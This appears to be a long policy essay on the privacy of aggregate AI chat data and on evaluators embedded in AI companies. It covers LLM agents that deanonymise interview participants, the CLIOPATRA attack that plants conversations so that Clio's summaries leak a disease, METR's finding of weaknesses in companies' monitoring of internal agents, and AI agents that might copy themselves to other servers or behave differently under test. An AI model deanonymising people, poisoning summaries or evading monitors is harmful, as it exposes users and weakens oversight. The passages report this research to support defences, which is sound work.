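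The inference test is the hardest to apply, because almost any finding lets people guess something about others. If a study finds that night-shift workers often ask about insomnia, you might conclude that your neighbour, a night nurse, sleeps badly. That wouldn't breach the test, because you would conclude the same even if your neighbour had never used a chatbot. The EDPB suggests checking this by comparing the results with and without the person's record. If the guess works only when the record is included, the results have revealed something about that person.

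Released results fail the test if an attack can identify even one person in a large dataset, provided the attacker can tell which guess is right. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) doesn't count a method as effective if it works out one employee's salary correctly and thousands wrongly, with no way to tell which one is correct.

*How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends imagining a "motivated intruder" who tries to identify someone in the data, and lets organisations ignore purely hypothetical risks. According to the law firm Boyes Turner, this intruder is reasonably competent, has resources such as the internet, and investigates, for example by asking people who know that person. AI has made such an intruder far more capable, so data that passed this test a few years ago might fail now. The EDPB expects AI agents to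 further reduce the time and cost of identifying people.

### How geneticists identified people

Biobanks learned early that aggregate data can expose individuals. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed how to tell whether a particular person's DNA was in a mixture, even when that person had contributed less than 0.1% of it. The method requires the person's genetic profile and checks, at many thousands of points in the genome, whether that profile is slightly closer to the mixture than to the general population. The difference at any one point is too small to be informative, but the combined differences show whether the person's DNA is present.

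The same method can show whether someone's data is included in a published table of how common each variant is among patients with a disease, which reveals that the person has the disease. The US National Institutes of Health took such tables off the open web in 2008 and didn't reopen most of them until 2018.

This attack is harder to use on chat data, because the attacker would already need a detailed record of the target's conversations. But it shows that checking each released number separately isn't enough, and that being in a dataset can itself be sensitive information, as it would be in a study of users in crisis.

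In 2013 Melissa Gymrek and colleagues identified people whose genomes researchers had published without names. Sons usually inherit both a surname and a Y chromosome from their fathers, and genealogy websites let people look up surnames by Y-chromosome markers. *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service* puts the share of white American men exposed to this method at 10–14%. By combining surnames with other public information, such as birth records, the team identified about 50 people, according to *The 10th Oxbridge varsity medical ethics debate*. A distant cousin's entry was enough to expose a man who had never used a genealogy site. A custodian therefore can't test whether its data can be linked to someone by examining that data alone.

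Ordinary health records can be even easier to link. UK Biobank's half a million participants were born over roughly 35 years, so only about 600 of them share any given birth month, birth year and sex. If a leaked file also includes the dates of hospital operations, a colleague who remembers when someone had a hip replacement could probably find that person's record and read the rest of it.

### Language models that identify authors

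In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they used AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and had AI agents search the web for that work. The agents found it for six of the interviews. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were theses, which have only one author.

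Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A spokesperson told Northeastern University (2026) that Anthropic follows rigorous de-identification protocols where research calls for anonymity. Consent is a good defence, but the AI interviewer had assured the largest group of participants, the general workforce, that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them. They could easily have taken that to mean nobody would work out who they were.

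Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. Their agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, so the agent would probably identify a smaller share of people who are.

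Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that they could verify. They couldn't tell how many people they had missed because nobody outside Anthropic had the real names, so they generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages and tested 15 model set-ups on them. The best identified 47–48% of the people. Masking the names of people, places and organisations gave little protection. After masking, at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of a sample of interviews where models had previously succeeded.

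The models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, 18–45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89–97% of those marked high-confidence. This matters under the EDPB's test because an attacker with such a model can tell which guesses to trust.

Most chatbot users have a smaller public profile than the people in these experiments, but they tell chatbots more private things. A company that asks users for permission to quote them should therefore warn them that someone may identify them even without their names.

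### Subtracting one number from another

Group descriptions and counts are much safer than text, but simple arithmetic can undo some of the protection. Anthropic gives an example in the privacy threat model for its pilot. Suppose a group contains 100 conversations, and the results show 70% with low user frustration and 29% with medium. The system hides the "high" category because it is too small. But:

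100 − 70 − 29 = 1

The hidden category therefore holds one conversation. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation. That seems right for frustration, but it would be harder to accept if the group were "Help for lighthouse engineers" and the hidden category were "currently suicidal". The usual remedy is to hide a second category. If the "medium" figure were also hidden, readers would learn only that 30 conversations were medium or high.

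Subtraction also works across separate publications. In the EDPB's example, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report adds that there are six engineers and that the five on one team earn €480,000. The sixth therefore earns €70,000, although both reports contain only totals.

Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study, which makes it very hard to subtract one study's results from another's. The company says it would reconsider the risk if it ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time. Researchers would need to follow users to learn what happens to people in crisis after a harmful reply.

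### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any combination of results can reveal, by adding carefully chosen random noise. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition:

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Here D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, M is the process that turns a dataset into published results, and E is any set of possible results. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of a result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, often zero. With ε at 0.5 and δ at zero, including someone's record can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely, because e^0.5 is about 1.65. This limit holds whatever the attacker already knows.

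To protect a count, the company can add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which usually gives values near zero and occasionally large ones. The typical size of the noise, called its scale, is the most that one person could change the count, divided by ε. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 if each user can add only one conversation, and 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 if each can add 20.

| | One conversation per user | Up to 20 per user |
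|---|---|---|
| Scale of the noise | 2 | 40 |
| Noise 95% of the time | Within 6 | Within 120 |
| A true count of 10,000 appears as | 9,994 to 10,006 | 9,880 to 10,120 |
| A true count of 10 appears as | 4 to 16 | −110 to 130 |

The noise hardly affects counts of common events, but it can obscure counts of rare ones, which safety researchers often study. Under the earlier assumptions for request A, one conversation in 1,000 involves a user in crisis, and 4% of those get a harmful reply. To keep the noise within 10% of the count at a scale of 2, the researchers would need 60 harmful replies, which would take 1.5 million conversations. At a scale of 40, they would need 1,200 harmful replies and 30 million conversations.

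The researchers could count users who received at least one harmful reply instead of counting the replies. Each user could then change the total by at most one, however many conversations they had. The study would lose some information about people who were harmed repeatedly, but it would still answer the main question.

Every further result weakens the guarantee. Ten counts about the same users, each with an ε of 0.5, have a combined ε of 5, and e^5 is about 148. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which questions to use the limited privacy budget on, so the method suits planned counts better than exploration. No budget would help someone find a single disastrous conversation, because differential privacy makes the results almost the same whether or not that conversation is in the data.

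### Google's private alternative to Insights

Urania, which Liu and colleagues built at Google, applies differential privacy to the kind of summaries that Anthropic Insights produces. It groups similar conversations with an algorithm that adds noise, then adds noise to each group's size and drops any group that comes out too small. A model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the group's description from the most common keywords. This second model isn't given the conversations, so it can't repeat private details from them.

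Urania's privacy protection removes detail from its results. Liu and colleagues used public chat data to compare Urania's topics with those from a simplified version of Clio. As they tightened the privacy settings, the share of topics that Urania captured fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. They suspect that the method drops certain kinds of conversation first but couldn't tell which kinds. If it drops unusual conversations first, safety researchers would lose the ones most useful to them.

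Google has since used Urania on real users' conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. They kept the total ε at or below 0.04, a very strict setting, and left out groups of fewer than 50 conversations. They still found more than 800 groups, including one for pictures of people in Brazil football shirts. But the noise made precise comparisons impossible on some measures, such as prompt length.

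The study shows that differential privacy can work at this scale for popular uses. It provides little evidence about rare harms, which the researchers weren't looking for. The privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than to everything a user wrote, so it is weaker for someone with several conversations in the sample. For someone with 20, ε is up to 0.8, which is still fairly strict.

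Researchers are working on better methods. *SHIP* (2026) proposes one and compares five methods that offer formal guarantees. It describes Urania as a differentially private version of Clio.

### Imperial College's test of the Anthropic release

Anthropic Insights has no mathematical guarantee that its results can't identify someone, so Anthropic asked people to attack them. The AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which studies privacy mainly from the attacker's side, received the group descriptions before publication. Its team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more.

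Anthropic also gave the team a threat model, a statement of what an attacker might want and be able to do. In the updated version that Anthropic published, the attacker succeeds by doing any of these things:

- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude or to something they discussed with it
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about members of a small group, such as one local congregation
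- linking an organisation to a private activity, such as an unannounced product

The attacker doesn't have to narrow the results to one person to succeed. Narrowing them to twenty people might be acceptable if the results reveal an interest in swimming, but not if they reveal a wish to leave a partner. The attacker knows how Insights works, has all the published results, and can use the open web and the most capable AI models.

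Imperial's team identified no user and found no violation of the threat model. It linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description kept distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach, since many unrelated people used the project. Besides raising its minimum group sizes, Anthropic plans to make descriptions less likely to copy distinctive phrases and to itself run Imperial's linking method on future releases.

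### An attack outside the threat model

The threat model assumes an outsider who works only from published results. *CLIOPATRA* tests a different attacker, who plants conversations resembling a target's so that Clio groups them together and its summary reveals something private. The test used invented medical conversations and the paper's own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system.

In samples of about 1,000 conversations, an attacker who knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom could name the disease in 39% of cases when Clio ran on Claude models, compared with 22% when guessing without Clio's summaries. In a sample of 100,000, when the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack extracted the disease from only 2% of the conversations, but it was right every time it gave an answer. Across four families of models, the model that checks summaries for private information flagged none of the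 163 summaries that had exposed a disease.

The attack did worse against Urania. It was right 15–51% of the time with ε at 25, depending on the model, and 58–100% of the time with ε at 50, compared with 100% against Clio. The formal guarantee at ε = 25 is almost meaningless, since e^25 is about 72 billion, so the noise protected people better in practice than the guarantee implies. One of the paper's three authors also helped build Urania, but the weakness they found in Clio doesn't depend on the comparison with Urania.

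Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort, because it publishes the sampling period only after a study and most planted conversations would never enter the sample. *CLIOPATRA* argues that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic's threat model covers malicious researchers only as people who might design a harmful question.

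Random sampling is Anthropic's best defence. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker needs to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation has only a 0.1% chance of being included. This protection would be weaker in request A, where a team searching all the traffic for users in crisis might include nearly every such conversation, so a planted one would almost certainly get in. A study like that should use differential privacy, or at least release only fixed categories and no written descriptions.

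In *Research highlight*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines argues that companies that choose not to use a provable privacy method should explain why they don't need one. He allowed that Clio might not need differential privacy, partly because he assumed Anthropic wasn't sharing its results publicly. Anthropic published the pilot's results a few months later.

### What a failed attack proves

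A skilled team at Imperial with good tools found no way to identify anyone, so a casual attacker is unlikely to succeed with the same data. The test can't show that no method exists, and it doesn't cover attackers with inside knowledge, more time or better models. Published results stay public, so someone could try again using a model released in 2028.

It is also unclear how often the team would have noticed that someone could be identified. Anthropic could test this by adding conversations from 100 volunteers, with their consent, and having the team try to identify them. If the team identifies none, the true success rate for similar people is probably below 3%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success at least 95% of the time. The volunteers should include people with unusual jobs or illnesses, since they are the easiest to identify.

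The attackers should also try a version with weaker protection, such as groups of five users. If they can't identify anyone there either, the test may show only that their methods are poor.

The choice of attacker to test against also depends on the study. Imperial's team searched the web, which makes sense for a random sample of Claude users. In request B, a delivery firm's agents read a supplier's emails, so the person most likely to recognise an employee in the investigators' report is someone who works at the supplier. A fair test would give the report to an attacker who has the supplier's staff list and knows the office gossip.

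## Evaluators inside the company and their right to publish

A researcher can request a dataset only if somebody knows what belongs in it. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether an AI company would notice if one of its own agents copied itself to another server. That depends on which systems the company monitors, how soon staff read the alerts, and whether engineers switch the monitoring off when it slows their work. Some of the evidence is in code, some is in internal messages, and the rest may be known only to an engineer who has never written it down. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, can read the code and messages and talk to the engineer.

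In return for access, companies usually want some control over what evaluators publish. During 2026, AI companies gave evaluators more access and gave up some of that control. But a company could still remove most of the key evidence from an evaluator's report, and one did so in November.

### What an insider can find

Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing a finished model from outside isn't enough. A company's staff often use a model long before its release, so the model could do serious damage before any outsider tests it. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. And a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. An insider can study the procedures directly and compare a model's test results with its behaviour in the company's everyday work.

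Even short visits have been productive. METR's *Updates* page lists a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported that it had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. A sample of logs might not have revealed these weaknesses, because logs record what agents have done, not what they could do undetected.

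### A pilot that companies could leave silently

METR wrote its Frontier Risk Report under a procedure it had agreed on with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to models and non-public information about what its models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report covering all four.

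The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which had required it to submit certain reports for approval. But a company could leave the pilot without a public announcement at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing its private report.

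METR acknowledged that needing companies' goodwill affected its report. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Each choice is justifiable, but together they probably made the report more favorable to the companies than it would have been if METR hadn't needed to be invited back.

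### How the terms changed in the autumn

Some older agreements gave the company even more power. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes to the review in response to Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

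In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's promise of "employee level" access at OpenAI as a response to Amodei's.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff can use its internal tools and systems about as freely as its own risk assessment team can, and that the company can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also supplied equipment and workspace, and that it can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

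OpenAI signed separate agreements with its four assessors in November. Transluce published its terms in detail, and they make a useful comparison with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected alignment tests, past transcripts, safety documents and a handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
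| Equipment | Company hardware and workspace | Company devices and temporary workspace |
| Veto over the report | None | None, but Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Redactions | Any non-public information, under the terms of METR's November report | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Disclosing redactions | METR can say whether they happened and whether findings depended on them | Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
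| Timing | METR published a week after its first assessment ended | OpenAI receives the report before publication |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, since Apollo Research argues for embedding evaluators partly because models can be dangerous before release. Transluce will test at least one such model, but only OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will learn the results. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can bring it disputes about access or redactions.

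Apollo Research's terms are better in one respect, because OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding simply for being unfavourable. OpenAI can still ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions. A more worrying clause bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule may prevent mistakes based on gossip, but talking to staff is one of the main reasons for working inside the company, and employees may know about problems that left no record.

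OpenAI's other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

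OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's seven principles for outside assessment, published in September, include time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that someone could exploit, but a company has no similar need to delay a finding that its tests were poor.

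Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. They get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Accenture is an odd choice for work that requires independence. In December 2025 it announced plans to train about 30,000 staff to use Claude, as part of a joint business with Anthropic that sells Claude-based services to companies. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but a report that put customers off Claude would hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture would be better suited to checking whether Anthropic follows a written procedure than to judging whether its models are safe.

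### METR's report on Anthropic

The first major test of the new arrangements was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. It assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. This took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly six months' work for one person.

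METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish this and its other main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

This is a good reason for some secrecy. If METR had explained which methods were saving Anthropic the most time, rivals could have copied them, and the report would have sped up what METR was warning about. But information that would help rivals is also commercially valuable to Anthropic, so readers can't tell how much the company removed for safety and how much for profit.

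Readers could still check part of the argument. The main estimate came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It put progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A sceptical reader can see from these figures that "twice as fast" depends on some disputable choices.

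METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what Anthropic had redacted. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently.

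The companion report shows more clearly why outsiders need access. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

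The public statement wasn't false, but outsiders couldn't have known how close to two the estimate was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The right to publish that disagreement is valuable even without all the evidence.

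Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September for publishing much more. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives her own views, not METR's. She thinks nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator's verdict isn't worth much without the evidence behind it. If evaluators publish their evidence, companies can learn from each other's safety practices, outside scientists can reach their own conclusions, and everyone can see which evaluators are competent.

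Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence about safeguards. A company loses little if its rivals learn to monitor their agents better. Evidence about what makes research faster is the hardest to justify publishing, so the November redactions shouldn't set the standard for other reports.

### What biobanks ask in return for access

UK Biobank has much less control over what researchers publish. Its contract requires them to publish, and its staff check that papers fit the approved project but don't screen them for unwelcome conclusions.

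Drug companies, unlike UK Biobank, have the same conflict of interest as AI companies. Boots, which made the leading brand of thyroid drug, funded a study of thyroid drugs by Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. She had completed it by 1990 and found that cheaper drugs worked just as well. Her contract required the company's written consent to publish, and the paper didn't appear until 1997. A veto can keep a finding secret for years, but if the company can only redact, readers at least know that a finding exists.

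Biobank researchers also have to return their results so that others can use them. An embedded evaluator could similarly leave its test questions, analysis code and unredacted evidence in a secure archive on the company's premises, with a copy of the index held elsewhere. A later evaluator could then repeat the work. Cotra mentions that METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods but didn't include its prompts or code. In a comment to TechCrunch quoted by EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

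### Clauses for an AI agreement

A fair agreement would have to protect real secrets without letting the company use secrecy to hide its mistakes. It could include these terms:

1. The company may request redactions only to protect personal information, to prevent attacks on its systems or users, to keep technical details from rivals, or to comply with the law. It must give a reason for each one.
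2. It has 15 working days to make its requests. After that, the evaluator may publish. An unfixed security flaw can justify up to 30 more working days, but only for the passages about that flaw.
3. The published report states how many passages the company removed, the reason for each, what kind of evidence they contained, and which conclusions relied on them.
4. An outside referee, chosen jointly before the work starts, reads the full text and settles disputes within ten working days.
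5. The evaluator may give the unredacted report to a regulator with authority over the company, and may warn it of serious danger at any time without permission.
6. Either side may end the agreement early, but the evaluator may announce that it ended and who ended it.

For technical secrets, the company should also have to offer a less precise version. If an evaluator writes that the computing power used for one training method rose from 8,000 chips to 25,000, the company could offer "roughly tripled" for the published report. This would reveal little to rivals while still giving readers information they can judge.

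There are precedents for the public note. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, staff member Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted: details of a checklist OpenAI had completed, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of these redactions had affected METR's conclusions. Such a note takes a few minutes to write and would be just as useful when the redactions did affect the conclusions.

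METR has also acted as something like a referee. METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of an Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. The following March, METR (2026) judged the redactions in another Anthropic report against four criteria. Both times METR was reviewing cuts to Anthropic's own text, but it can't referee Anthropic's cuts to METR's text because it is a party to that dispute. OpenAI's board committee isn't a full solution either, since it belongs to the foundation behind OpenAI. The referee should have the technical knowledge to recognise a real secret and no income from either side beyond a fixed fee.

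Suppose embedded evaluators investigate request B, in which a delivery firm's agents read a supplier's emails. They find that the AI company had shortened a safety check two weeks earlier to cut computing costs. The company asks them to remove the whole paragraph about this finding as confidential. The referee lets it remove the name of the check and how it works, which could help attackers, but not the date or the reason for the change. The date and reason are embarrassing, but other companies need to know them to avoid the same mistake.

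### How evaluators keep secrets

Companies won't share much with an evaluator who leaks. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which company made it or can see what it writes, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them against confirming that they don't have access to something, because people could use such answers to work out what they do have.

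METR's rules also bar staff from commenting on AI companies based on non-public information. This restriction is necessary, but it makes the terms for official reports more important, because the evaluator's staff can't mention a finding in an interview or at a conference if the company has removed it from the report.

Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near misses. Embedding evaluators in the company helps protect its secrets because they can work on its equipment and needn't bring those secrets back to their own office.

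### Who pays evaluators and who their friends are

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It can afford to because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it accepts a large amount of free model use, which it relies on for both research and evaluations. A company could make METR's work harder by withdrawing that free use, so evaluators should publish the value of such gifts. An industry fund that paid every evaluator's computing costs would be even better.

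Social ties, as well as money, can create conflicts of interest. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, whereas a bank can't withdraw a government supervisor's access.

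The objection about authority is hard to answer, and it would apply to any evaluator that Anthropic invited. The objection about friendship became weaker in November, when METR said publicly that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence and that its August statement could have been more informative. Still, METR's account of its pilot shows that relationships influence smaller decisions, such as which redactions to challenge.

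Some of these problems can be fixed. An agreement could run for a fixed term and bar the company from ending it early over a finding, and more than one evaluator could cover the same subject. Evaluators should declare close friendships and relationships as well as investments, and wait a year or two before taking a job at a company they assessed. OpenAI has rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may be tested soon. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor. Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition.

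### What embedded staff should see of users' conversations

"Employee-like" access shouldn't include freely reading users' conversations, which most employees have no reason to do either. The embedded assessments so far have mainly covered training, internal use and monitoring, and the evidence for those comes from the company's own tests and agents.

Users' conversations can still turn up in that evidence. Transluce will review a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, and METR will sample similar records at OpenAI. If a company trains on conversations from consenting users, some of those transcripts may begin with a real person's message. The company should label each transcript's source and withhold those based on users' messages, unless the evaluator needs them and the users agreed to let outsiders read them.

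Sometimes an evaluator will need to study real use, for example to find out whether staff responded when the monitoring system flagged a dangerous conversation. The evaluator could start with records that show when the system raised each flag, who opened it, and what they did next, but contain no text from the conversations. If 40 of 1,000 flags had no response, the evaluator could ask the access committee for permission to read some of those 40 conversations, with names removed and sensitive details hidden where possible. The company should log each conversation the evaluator opens, as it would for an employee.

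The evaluator should choose which of the 40 to read, because the company could pick the harmless ones. An evaluator who suspects that the company left flags off the list could also have software search the full logs and return only a count. If the count didn't match the list, the evaluator would have good reason to ask to see more.

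## Detecting misuse and responding to a breach

A programme with thousands of approved users should expect some of them to mishandle the data, however carefully its committee chose them. UK Biobank has dealt with two such breaches, in 2025 and 2026. It has described the second in detail, and an AI company can use that account to plan its own response.

### Records published with code

Scientific journals increasingly ask researchers to publish their code so others can check the results. Some of UK Biobank's researchers uploaded participants' records with their code, mostly to GitHub. UK Biobank introduced mandatory training, automated daily scans for misplaced data, and sanctions for anyone who shared data accidentally. It also suspended a major US university because one of its researchers had been careless. After The Guardian reported on the leaks on March 14, 2026, UK Biobank published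 a response to the claims.

UK Biobank also tries to get files taken down when they turn up on GitHub or on smaller sites such as Zenodo and Gitee. But a takedown doesn't remove copies people have already made, and scanning public sites can't find files shared privately.

The leaks were possible because researchers had the records on their own computers. According to the June report by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee, more than 4,000 projects received downloads between 2012 and mid-2024. The contract required researchers to delete the data when a project ended, but about 700 institutions have not confirmed the deletion, despite reminders.

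### The listings on Xianyu

On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics that anyone could download free, but three seemed to offer individual participants' records. The seller of one claimed that it covered all 500,000 participants and included their diagnosis codes. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reports that the data could also include month and year of birth, socioeconomic status and lifestyle habits.

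Staff could trace the records because UK Biobank gives participants different code numbers in different projects. In two cases, a screenshot was enough to identify a project.

- At Second Xiangya Hospital, the lead researcher said that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data.
- At Tongji Hospital, the lead researcher blamed a temporary employee who had got in through a registered researcher's account.
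- The third listing showed code numbers from a project that Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital was running with China-Japan Union Hospital. But the dataset that the Beijing hospital examined had come from a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. In June, UK Biobank still couldn't explain this.

The government named Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union as the sources. UK Biobank has banned these three and Tongji. UK Biobank acknowledges that it relied heavily on the institutions' own accounts and had little opportunity to verify them, and a hospital has an obvious reason to blame a student or a temporary worker.

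UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. However, one of its contractors obtained an extract of real records from one listing, so at least one seller was able and willing to supply them. The lack of a confirmed sale is weak evidence that nobody else has a copy.

### Which safeguards failed

| What happened | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers uploaded records with their code | Control of copies already released | UK Biobank relied on institutions to look after old downloads and delete them |
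| Unregistered people used the platform | Vetting | Staff had vetted the owner of the account, not the person using it |
| Users saved altered records as results | Download rules | The platform blocked UK Biobank's original files, but not files that users had made from them |
| Those files left the platform | Export monitoring | Nobody checked files before they left, and alerts about unusual downloads came afterwards |
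| Sellers advertised the records | Contract | UK Biobank could ban the institutions, but the people selling the data had probably never signed anything |

Approved accounts were the source because people outside UK Biobank normally used them to reach the records. Someone who can borrow a colleague's login doesn't need to hack anything. Having many users also adds risk. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers when it closed the platform, and even if 99.99% of them were careful and honest, about three would not be.

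Moving to a cloud platform had solved some problems. Whole genomes never left it, most new projects no longer received their own copies of the other data, and UK Biobank could cut off every user within hours. The platform also handles withdrawals better than downloads did, because nobody can automatically remove data from a file on a researcher's laptop. *Updating Projects for Participant Withdrawal*, a guide from DNAnexus, the company that runs the platform, says the system automatically removes a withdrawn participant's data from any project that hasn't removed it within 90 days.

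But researchers needed to export their results, and the platform had no airlock to check them. UK Biobank knew about this weakness. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep family doctors' records off the platform until output checks were in place, but hospital diagnoses and other health data stayed on it without those checks.

A month before the breach, medConfidential had also complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking". A 2025 audit by NHS England had rated the risk "Low", but it examined how UK Biobank passed NHS data on to other organisations, and an audit of procedures can easily miss a flaw in the software.

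### The first weeks

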